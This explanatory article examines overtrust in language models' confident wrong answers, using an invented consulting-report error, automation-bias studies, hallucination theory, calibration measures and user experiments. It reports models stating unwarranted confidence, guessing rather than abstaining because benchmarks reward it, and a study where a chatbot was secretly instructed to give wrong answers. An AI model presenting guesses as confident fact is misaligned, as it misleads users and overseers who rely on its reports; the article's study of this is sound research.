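# Overtrust in confident but wrong AI answers, and responsibility for work that people and AI produce together

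## What overtrust is, and why it raises a question of responsibility

Overtrust in AI is the belief that an AI system's answers are more reliable than they are. Psychologists and engineers first observed the problem in pilots and plant operators. It now concerns anyone who uses a language model for knowledge work (paid work whose product is analysis, advice, text, code or a judgement). Language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems trained on text that answer in ordinary language. Their wrong answers sound as confident as their right ones. When a wrong answer ends up in finished work, someone has to take responsibility for it, and the people involved often disagree about who that should be.

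In an invented example, a manufacturer of commercial dishwashers hires a consulting firm to estimate the annual market in a country it may enter. A junior analyst at the firm asks a language model. The answer is €400 million, with the explanation that this is the country's 80,000 or so restaurant and canteen kitchens multiplied by about €5,000 per machine. Both inputs are correct. But a commercial dishwasher lasts about ten years, so only a tenth of those kitchens buy one each year, and the true figure is €40 million. The analyst finds the explanation sensible and copies the number into his draft. His manager reads the draft, finds it sensible too, and signs it. The client builds a warehouse sized for the larger market and loses €6 million.

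The consultants' report is a joint output, meaning that a person and an AI both contributed to it. The €400 million figure is what is usually called a hallucination, a plausible but false statement by a language model, though people more often associate the word with invented court cases. One wrong answer isn't enough to judge the model's calibration, the match between its stated confidence and its accuracy, because calibration is measured over many answers. If a well-calibrated model gives a thousand answers with 80% confidence, about 800 will be right and about 200 will be wrong.

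### Two ways to go wrong

The analyst believed the figure and also used it. A person can do one without the other, so researchers have separate words for them. Overtrust is the belief, and overreliance is accepting a wrong AI answer or acting on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or lighten their workload, whatever they think of it. The manager, for example, may have had a low opinion of chatbots but signed because the report was due at five.

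The opposite mistake is underreliance, which means rejecting or ignoring a correct AI answer. Researchers have studied it less, although *The Decision to Verify* (2026) says it may be just as harmful. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct AI answers and rejecting wrong ones.

Suppose the analyst asks the model 100 questions over a few months, and the model answers 80 correctly (the numbers are invented).

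| | Analyst accepts | Analyst rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 72 (appropriate reliance) | 8 (underreliance) | 80 |
| Model wrong | 12 (overreliance) | 8 (appropriate reliance) | 20 |

His overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that he accepts, 12 out of 20, or 60%. His underreliance rate is the share of right answers that he rejects, 8 out of 80, or 10%. He handles 80 of the 100 answers appropriately, the same number as if he had accepted every answer without reading it.

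After the dishwasher incident, he becomes suspicious of the model in general. He now accepts only 6 of the 20 wrong answers, but he also rejects 24 of the 80 right ones.

| Analyst's habit | Overreliance | Underreliance | Appropriate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 80 |
| Suspicious of everything | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 70 |
| Accepts everything | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 80 |
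| Better at spotting errors | 6 of 20 (30%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 90 |

General suspicion halves the rate at which he accepts wrong answers, but it triples the rate at which he rejects right ones and leaves him with fewer appropriate decisions than before. Whether he is worse off overall depends on how much harm each mistake does. Rejecting a right answer might lead to an afternoon of unnecessary research. If accepting a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the total harm is 12*c* + 8 under his original habit and 6*c* + 24 under his suspicious one, so suspicion is better whenever *c* is above about 2.7. It is clearly better when €6 million is at stake, but probably not for a list of restaurant names. Only the last row, where he gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones, improves on the original whatever the value of *c*.

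Real data show the same tradeoff in the other direction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable and gave them advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The cars were chosen so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw only the model's overall verdict rejected 32.2% of the right advice (underreliance) and accepted 56.2% of the wrong advice (overreliance). Another group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, each with a written explanation. This group rejected less of the right advice (22.6%) but accepted more of the wrong advice (64.6%). The extra verdicts and explanations made people more willing to agree with the model, whether it was right or wrong.

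The evidence that underreliance fell is stronger than the evidence that overreliance rose. The differences among the experiment's four groups in how people handled wrong advice could be due to chance. But when Mishra and colleagues pooled the groups, showing the separate verdicts raised acceptance of wrong advice from 58.1% to 64.2%, a difference that just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. Total accuracy rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the most detailed, still below the 75% that people would have scored by accepting every verdict.

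A two-by-two table leaves out what the person would have decided alone. If the analyst had already made the same mistake and reached €400 million before consulting the model, the table would still count his answer as overreliance, even though the model changed nothing. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) therefore set out eight combinations, since the person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong. A stricter method, which they credit to Schemmer and colleagues, excludes cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. It measures how often people who began right kept their answer despite wrong advice, and how often people who began wrong switched to right advice.

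That method requires a record of each person's first judgement, and 20 of the 22 experiments got one by having people answer before they saw the advice. Office workers seldom do this. The analyst went straight to the model, so nobody can establish what he would have estimated without it, which makes it hard to divide the blame by contribution later. The research is also limited because 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people, not professionals working in their own field.

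### Cockpits and control rooms

The worry is older than language models. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial plants that people still cite whenever a machine does the work and a human watches it. She observed that the designer of an automated plant tends to see the operator as unreliable and tries to eliminate him. But the designer cannot automate everything, so the operator keeps the remaining tasks, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

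Bainbridge gave several reasons why people do this badly. Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making them keep a log does not help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Their skill at running the plant by hand decays while the machine runs it, yet they need that skill most when something unusual goes wrong. The operator must also judge whether the computer's decisions are good, although the firm installed it because it makes better decisions than the operator does. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The manager who signs the market report has a similar task if the firm uses the model because it can supply more information about more markets than the staff can.

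Two more of Bainbridge's points apply directly to AI. An automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, and she concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She also expected the most successful systems to need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice at stepping in. Her paper also gives an example of operators trusting automation too little. At one plant, management had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

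In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave these failures the names that much later work uses. Misuse is overreliance on automation. Disuse is neglect of it, which they said is commonly caused by false alarms. For example, if a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of normal hours, operators hear about ten false alarms for every real one and soon learn to ignore it. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for how people will perform afterwards. A consulting firm that gives its juniors a language model and halves the time for review might be an example. In such cases, part of the blame also falls on the people whose earlier decisions contributed to the visible mistake, not just on the person who made it.

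Overtrust stems from what psychologists working on cockpit automation called automation bias, a tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that isolates this tendency. Eighty students flew a simplified flight simulation while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. They knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate. On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of the six instructions.

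Yet the group with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the group without it. Removing the aid would have prevented one kind of error but led to even more errors of other kinds.

The same students also show that people can overrely on an aid without overtrusting it. They underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%, yet they still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. Skitka found more errors of both kinds among the students who said that the aid had let them offload responsibility for the task. That is a correlation among about 40 people, so it does not show which came first.

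Skitka's follow-up study with 144 students is relevant to the manager's signature. It compared people working alone with crews of two who shared responsibility for monitoring. Neither the second person nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made a measurable difference. The students had little at stake in the laboratory, and a manager with a professional reputation may well read more carefully than a student earning course credit. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that having a second person look at the same output adds a second check.

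### When the advice is prose

Much of this also applies to language models, as *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) explicitly argues. The person who used to write the text or code now supervises a system that produces it. The differences mostly make the supervisor's job harder.

Skitka's students could see a gauge on the screen that contradicted the aid. The analyst gets no such warning when the model's figure for the dishwasher market is wrong by a factor of ten, and the sentence containing the error reads like the sentences around it. By Bainbridge's standard, this is about as bad as a failure can be. To find the error, the analyst has to use knowledge from outside the answer, in this case that dishwashers last for years.

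The advice also comes with reasons, which should help people catch mistakes. In the dishwasher case, the explanation exposed the flaw to anyone who thought to ask how often a kitchen replaces its machine. But fluent explanations also make advice more credible, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes, even when the advice is bad. In the used-car experiment, explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but they did not make participants better at catching the model's mistakes. Participants rejected wrong advice about as often without explanations (40.0%) as with them (37.7%). Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for the extreme case, in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of their own reasoning.

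A language model also covers a much wider range of subjects than an autopilot does. It will discuss dishwashers, employment law and drug doses in the same tone, and a user who has a routine for checking the first may have none for the other two. Its answers are also often partly right. In the dishwasher case, the number of kitchens, the price and the multiplication were right, and only the words "a year" were wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that such answers don't fit the accept-or-reject scheme behind most of the measurements. Over a long conversation, a person uses some of what the model offers, rewrites some and adopts its framing of the question, and there may be no single moment at which they accepted anything. The two-by-two table is still a good way to think about the problem, but it fits a single verdict, such as one on a used car, much better than it fits a forty-page report.

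Better models make fewer errors, but that alone will not remove the difficulty. Ibrahim and colleagues expect the remaining errors to be harder to detect because the output around them is so convincing. Checkers will also have fewer errors to keep them alert. If the model errs once in 200 answers, an analyst who verifies three a day will typically go months without finding an error.

### Who answers for the €6 million?

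The analyst can blame the manager who signed, the manager can blame the analyst who did the research, and both can blame the company that built the model. The company can reply that it warns users to check important facts. The model produced the wrong figure, but nobody can punish it or make it pay. Either one or more of the others must answer for the loss, or this is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seemingly ought to answer although no one meets the conditions of responsibility.

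## How models come to state wrong answers with confidence

The model developer's share of responsibility for the €6 million depends partly on where the wrong figure came from. Developers train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using human ratings and other feedback, comparing versions on standard tests along the way. Each of these steps can lead the model to give wrong answers with no sign of doubt.

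### Predicting text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that this produces errors even if every sentence in that text is true. They asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

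Their proof compares writing with sorting. Mix true statements about birthdays with an equal number of false ones, and have a program sort them. Any language model can do the sorting: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and otherwise reject it. Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

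where δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. It is normally small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would predict the text better. Now take a person whose birthday appears nowhere in the text. Sorting true from false is then a coin toss, with an error rate of one half, and twice one half is 1. There is one right date and there are 364 wrong ones, so the next term takes off only 1/364. If the model names a date, it will almost certainly be wrong.

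Models also make mistakes on facts that appear only once in their training text. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear on the list only once. The next bird then has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to a species not on the list. By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the text repeats it often.

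Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur in almost every document, so a model learns them nearly perfectly. As a result, even when it gets a figure wrong, such as the size of a market, the sentence is still well written.

Other errors come from a poor method rather than a missing fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers), spelled the word out and found one D. The dishwasher figure may have involved both problems. If no text gave the market's size, the model had to work it out in steps, and it left one out.

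None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. So why haven't developers trained their models to say "I don't know" more often?

### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right earns 0.1 points on average if it guesses and 0 if it answers "I don't know". Guessing therefore has the higher average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

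Now take away *L* points for each wrong answer. If *p* is the probability of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. That is more than the 0 for abstaining when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (*L*) | Answer only if *p* is above | Average score of the 10% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.1 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.0 |

With a penalty of just one ninth of a point, the 10% guess only breaks even. In business the penalty can be very large. If a right figure would have earned the dishwasher manufacturer €60,000 and the wrong one cost it €6 million, *L* is 100, and the model should have answered only if it was more than 99% likely to be right.

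Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave it partial credit, but might still score it below a fair answer containing a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a company post about the research, shows how such scoring can favour the less reliable model by comparing two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table below apply the scoring rules above.

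| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |

On accuracy alone the older o4-mini wins by two points, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the research, reports an experiment in which four models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This safeguard reduced both wrong and right answers. Accuracy fell from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for OpenAI's GPT-5, so a developer who chose between versions by accuracy would discard the safeguard. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, the safeguard instead raised Gemini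 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28.

The researchers propose printing the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess if wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain if they do. Their argument is mostly about incentives. The experiment shows which version a given score favours, but not that changing the scores would lead developers to build more cautious models. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which, like any developer, is free to ignore a bad test. Still, the arithmetic is right, and it explains why a company that wants fewer errors might keep releasing models that guess.

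### Ratings that favour assured answers

After pretraining, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then adjust the model to produce answers that such raters prefer. Suppose one answer puts the dishwasher market at €400 million and another explains that the figure depends on how often kitchens replace their machines. A rater who has two minutes to decide and knows nothing about dishwashers may well prefer the first.

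*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) asserts, without showing it experimentally, that tuning on human ratings rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. Measurements of GPT-4 that Kalai and colleagues reprint provide some indirect evidence for this. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning, the stage that includes tuning on ratings. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of other feedback in the same stage. Tuning on ratings has also reduced some errors, such as the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. It therefore probably makes some answers more accurate but makes others sound more confident than they should.

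### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers group a model's answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. This is the expected calibration error. With invented data on 100 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 5 points |
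| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The calibration error is (20 × 5 + 30 × 10 + 50 × 15) / 100 = 11.5 points, which papers usually write as 0.115. Overconfidence is a separate measure, equal to average confidence minus overall accuracy, which here is 83.5% − 74% = 9.5 points. It is smaller than the calibration error because the model was slightly underconfident in the first group, which offsets some of the overconfidence in the others.

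A low calibration error is not enough to make stated confidence useful. If a model answers 74% of questions correctly and states 74% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help an analyst decide which answers to check.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but got 79% of answers right. They were most overconfident on hard questions and substantially underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people. A statistical explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal that falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder.

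One of their tests isolates difficulty. It gives a person's sex and current age, then asks the model to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. Over the whole test, the ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence when the true figure was 52.8%. The reasoning models were nearly accurate, averaging 53.5% when the true figure was 54.2%.

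*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) hypothesizes that longer reasoning makes models overconfident because a long chain of steps that agree with each other raises the confidence they state at the end. The result above counts against this hypothesis. But reasoning models differ from chat models in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't rule out that a single model grows more overconfident the longer it reasons.

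### Internal probability, stated confidence and accuracy

Before a model writes a word, it computes a probability for each word that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it gives to "B" is an internal measure of its confidence in B. The confidence its wording expresses can be quite different, and neither has to match how often the model is right. In the dishwasher case, the model might have given its figure a probability of 55%, written "The annual market is €400 million" without a hedge, and been right on only 40% of similar questions.

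Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested how far models' internal and stated confidence diverge. Models answered a question and rated their confidence. Later they saw their answer again and either submitted it to an imaginary user or replied "I don't know". A good confidence measure should usually be higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. When a right answer was randomly paired with a wrong one, internal probability was higher for the right answer 62% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and test. For confidence ratings on a labelled scale, the figure was only 53% to 65%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

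The ratings were much better at predicting whether the model would submit the answer than whether the answer was correct. The pattern also held in four reasoning models. Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects its readiness to commit to an answer. When a chatbot says it is 90% confident, the number may be a better guide to whether it would stand by that answer than to whether the answer is right.

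A model's internal activity can contain a better estimate of whether its answer is right than the confidence it states, and developers may be able to train it to state that estimate. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a reasoning model that stated a confidence of 90 out of 100 in a wrong answer, although a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activity gave well-calibrated estimates. Training one model, Qwen3-14B, to state the formula's estimate cut its calibration error from 0.178 to 0.024 on the kind of questions used in training and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other kinds. Overconfident wording therefore seems to be at least partly a product of training, which a developer can change. These results cover short factual questions, whose answers are easy to check. To fit such a formula to market forecasts, developers would first have to find out which forecasts were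 right.

### Overconfidence in reasoning, and what it does to users

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate yes-or-no reasoning problems, to avoid questions the models could have memorised. All five models overestimated their chance of being right, from 20% for OpenAI's o1 to 60% for the older GPT-3.5. Their stated confidence was about the same even though their accuracy differed widely. People who answered a sample of the questions were about as accurate as GPT-4o but overestimated themselves by only four points, expecting to get 70% right and getting 66%.

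The models were less confident on questions they were more likely to get wrong, but their confidence fell much less than their accuracy. For GPT-4o and o1, a 10-point drop in confidence went with a drop in accuracy of about 25 points. For example, if answers given with 95% confidence were right 80% of the time, answers given with 85% confidence would be right only about 55% of the time.

In a second experiment, people answered first, then saw a model's answer and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose more. Seeing only the answer added 4.2 points to their overconfidence, roughly doubling it, while seeing both the answer and the model's stated confidence added 7.6 points, nearly tripling it. Showing the model's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy. When the model was only 80% to 90% confident, its answers made people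 more overconfident without making them more accurate.

The models were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may state their confidence more accurately. The experiment still shows that adding a confidence figure to an answer can do harm if the figure is too high.

### Using internal confidence to abstain

If a model's internal confidence is informative, the model could use it to decide when not to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that models already do this to some extent. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain, along with a warning to be careful.

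| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 63.7% | 36.3% | 0% |
| May abstain | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |

GPT-4o's internal confidence in the first round was by far the best predictor of which questions it would skip in the second. By skipping, the model avoided 22.9 wrong answers per 100 questions but also gave up 33.7 right ones. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. A consulting firm might accept it for a market estimate but not for a first list of restaurant names.

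To test whether low confidence causes a model to abstain, the researchers directly altered confidence in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They found the pattern of internal activity that separated high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted it while the model worked. The unaltered model abstained on 28.2% of questions. At the strongest settings, raising its confidence reduced abstention to 7.0%, and lowering its confidence increased abstention to 66.5%.

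The ability is unreliable, though. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. Gemma did not follow an instruction to abstain below a given level of confidence until they reworded it. GPT-4o followed that instruction too cautiously. With a threshold of about 46%, it still abstained half the time when its internal confidence was 80%. All the questions were multiple choice with four options, a format that consultants' questions seldom take.

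### How often the models of late 2026 answer when they should abstain

The most recent figures come from the AA-Omniscience test, which covers factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for an error equals the credit for a right answer. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, even the best models scored slightly above 0.

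Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) drops questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with a net score of 67 and 79% of questions answered correctly. The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model did not get right that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining or answering in part. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%. The gap between Fable 5.2's two scores implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Since it did not get 21% right, its hallucination rate is about 57%.

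Fable 5.2 gives the most right answers, but when it lacks the right one, it gives a wrong answer more often than it declines to answer. Over 100 questions, it gives about 12 wrong answers, while Gemini 4 Carbon gives no more than about 4, whatever Carbon's accuracy. Which assistant is better depends on *L*, the penalty for each wrong answer. With *L* = 1, Fable 5.2 scores higher. With *L* = 9, its 12 wrong answers would lose it 108 points, more than the 79 it earned, so it would have scored higher by answering nothing.

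A model doesn't need much knowledge to have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, ranks third with a rate of 8%. One reason this can happen, according to OpenAI, is that a model that knows no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

More capable models don't always abstain better. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. But of the questions it did not get right, it gave wrong answers to 72.6%, up from 63.6%. Per 100 questions, that is about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones. The net score stayed level, although Claude Fable 5.1 would rank higher on accuracy alone.

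These questions are deliberately hard, so the error rate in everyday office use should be lower. Letting a model search the web also reduces errors, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the incentive to guess remains when the search finds nothing conclusive.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's summary of its Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave, says it is better to express uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which the company uses to train its Claude models, asks them to be calibrated and open about how confident they are.

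A model could follow such rules and still answer far too often. The Model Spec ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but Kalai and colleagues note that this is only a ranking. It sets no value for *L*, so it doesn't specify what chance an answer must have of being right before the model should give it.

They also tested explicit penalties. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 all abstained more as the stated threshold rose, which the developers' rules would require. But at thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the double-checking safeguard, which is worse than they would have scored by replying "I don't know" to every question.

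Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 before it published the constitution, so that result can't be a breach of it. Fable 5.2 is more recent, and its implied rate of 57% suggests that the request for calibration has not yet produced a model that reliably abstains. But a model can also comply by giving an answer with a warning, such as "probably about €400 million, but check how often kitchens replace their machines", and a test that counts answers only as right, wrong or missing gives no credit for the warning.

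## How readers come to believe a fluent wrong answer

The analyst, who knew nothing about dishwashers, got a figure of €400 million and a neat multiplication. A warning to check how often kitchens replace their machines would have helped him. A reader in his position can't judge the content of an answer, so he decides whether to believe it by how well it reads, how long it is, whether it gives reasons and how sure it sounds.

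### Cues that right and wrong answers share

Cues such as a confident tone are often worth using with people. Suppose a colleague answers 80% of questions correctly and sounds sure in 90% of his right answers but only 30% of his wrong ones (the numbers are invented). Out of 100 answers, he sounds sure in 72 right ones and 6 wrong ones, so when he sounds sure, he is right 92% of the time (72/78).

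Suppose a language model is also right 80% of the time, but sounds confident in 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 76 will be confident and right, and 18 will be confident and wrong. A confident answer therefore has about an 81% chance of being right, barely more than the 80% for any answer. A reader who trusts the model's confident tone as much as a colleague's will believe it far too readily. Good grammar, length and an explanation are similarly weak evidence, because a model can produce all of them whether or not its answer is right.

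Even people assigned to evaluate answers rely on these cues. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators scored answers from several models in three rounds. They often failed to separate correctness from relevance and consistency, and they relied more on how an answer looked as the tasks became denser. The scoring forms changed along with the tasks, so the denser material may not be the only cause of this increase.

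Supporting material can make people more confident even when they are wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, some unaided and others with a model's explanation, retrieved passages or both. Unaided people had low confidence. People with help had an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when their judgement was wrong. Retrieved passages made people more confident than the model's explanations did, whether their judgement was right or wrong.

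### What models know and what people think they know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's internal confidence its explanations convey to readers. They recorded the probability each model assigned to its own answer, then asked people to read the model's explanation and estimate how likely the answer was to be right.

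OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers picked questions that covered the models' full range of confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

| | Model's internal confidence | People, usual explanation | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 15.0 points |
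| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 22.5 points |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Right answer rated above wrong one, GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| Right answer rated above wrong one, PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| Right answer rated above wrong one, GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% | 69% |

Guessing would score 50% in the lower three rows, and people who read the usual explanations did only a little better. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. People who rated themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not measurably better at judging answers about it.

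The researchers then had the models defend their answers in different ways. On one question, GPT-3.5 produced reasons to fit whichever tone they requested. The question was about two carts that collide and stick together, and the model correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. It cited the conservation of momentum when told to be sure, but when told to be unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, although they were stuck together.

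People believed answers that began "I am not sure" much less than answers that began "I am sure". They were also more confident in an answer the longer its explanation was. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and the degree of certainty, in about 9 words. Yet people rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation. If they had been weighing the reasons, more reasons should have helped. Steyvers and colleagues infer that people processed the explanations at a shallow level.

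The last column of the table estimates what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. The researchers calculated it using only the ratings in which the two happened to match. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data, which inflates the result. For GPT-3.5, the average result over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than with the usual explanations.

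People got better at judging when to doubt the model, but their answers did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions they also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Similarly, an analyst who learns that €400 million is doubtful still has to find the true figure.

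Human ratings may be one reason the usual explanations sound so sure. Another, suggested by Steyvers and colleagues, is that once a model has written an answer, it continues with text that makes that answer likely, which in practice means producing arguments for it.

### Puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong half the time

Office workers seldom put a probability on an answer; they either use it or don't. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, recorded what people did with a chatbot's wrong answers when they were free to ignore them. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people in all, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In an invented example of the same type, a kettle and a mug cost €22 together, and the kettle costs €20 more than the mug. The mug costs €1, but many people say €2, which would make the kettle €22 and the pair €24.

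Each person got seven puzzles, and most also had a chatbot, GPT-4o, on the same page. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. People were free to ignore the chatbot and could type any answer they liked.

In the first experiment, with 359 people in a university laboratory, participants without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Participants with one solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on a little over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

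The chatbot caused only some of those accepted errors, because people without a chatbot also got more than half the puzzles wrong. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all the puzzles, but people consulted it on only 52.8% of them. If it had no effect on the puzzles where they didn't consult it, it lowered accuracy by 14.3/0.528, or about 27 points, on the puzzles where they did. That assumption is plausible, because in the second experiment people who used the chatbot once or never did about as well as people without one. On this estimate, people accepted about 80 wrong answers in every 100 consultations with a wrong chatbot. They would have got about 27 of those puzzles right without it and the other 53 wrong anyway.

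Having a chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100, 11.7 points higher than people without one did, although their average accuracy was only about five points higher. People who happened to face more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

Shaw and Nave expected people in a hurry to rely on the chatbot more. In the second experiment, with 485 people, they gave half the participants 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, with 450 people, they paid half the participants 20 cents for each right answer, with a ticket for a $20 lottery, and told them immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. Everyone in both experiments did one puzzle without the chatbot. The table compares the results of that puzzle with those of people who used the chatbot at least twice.

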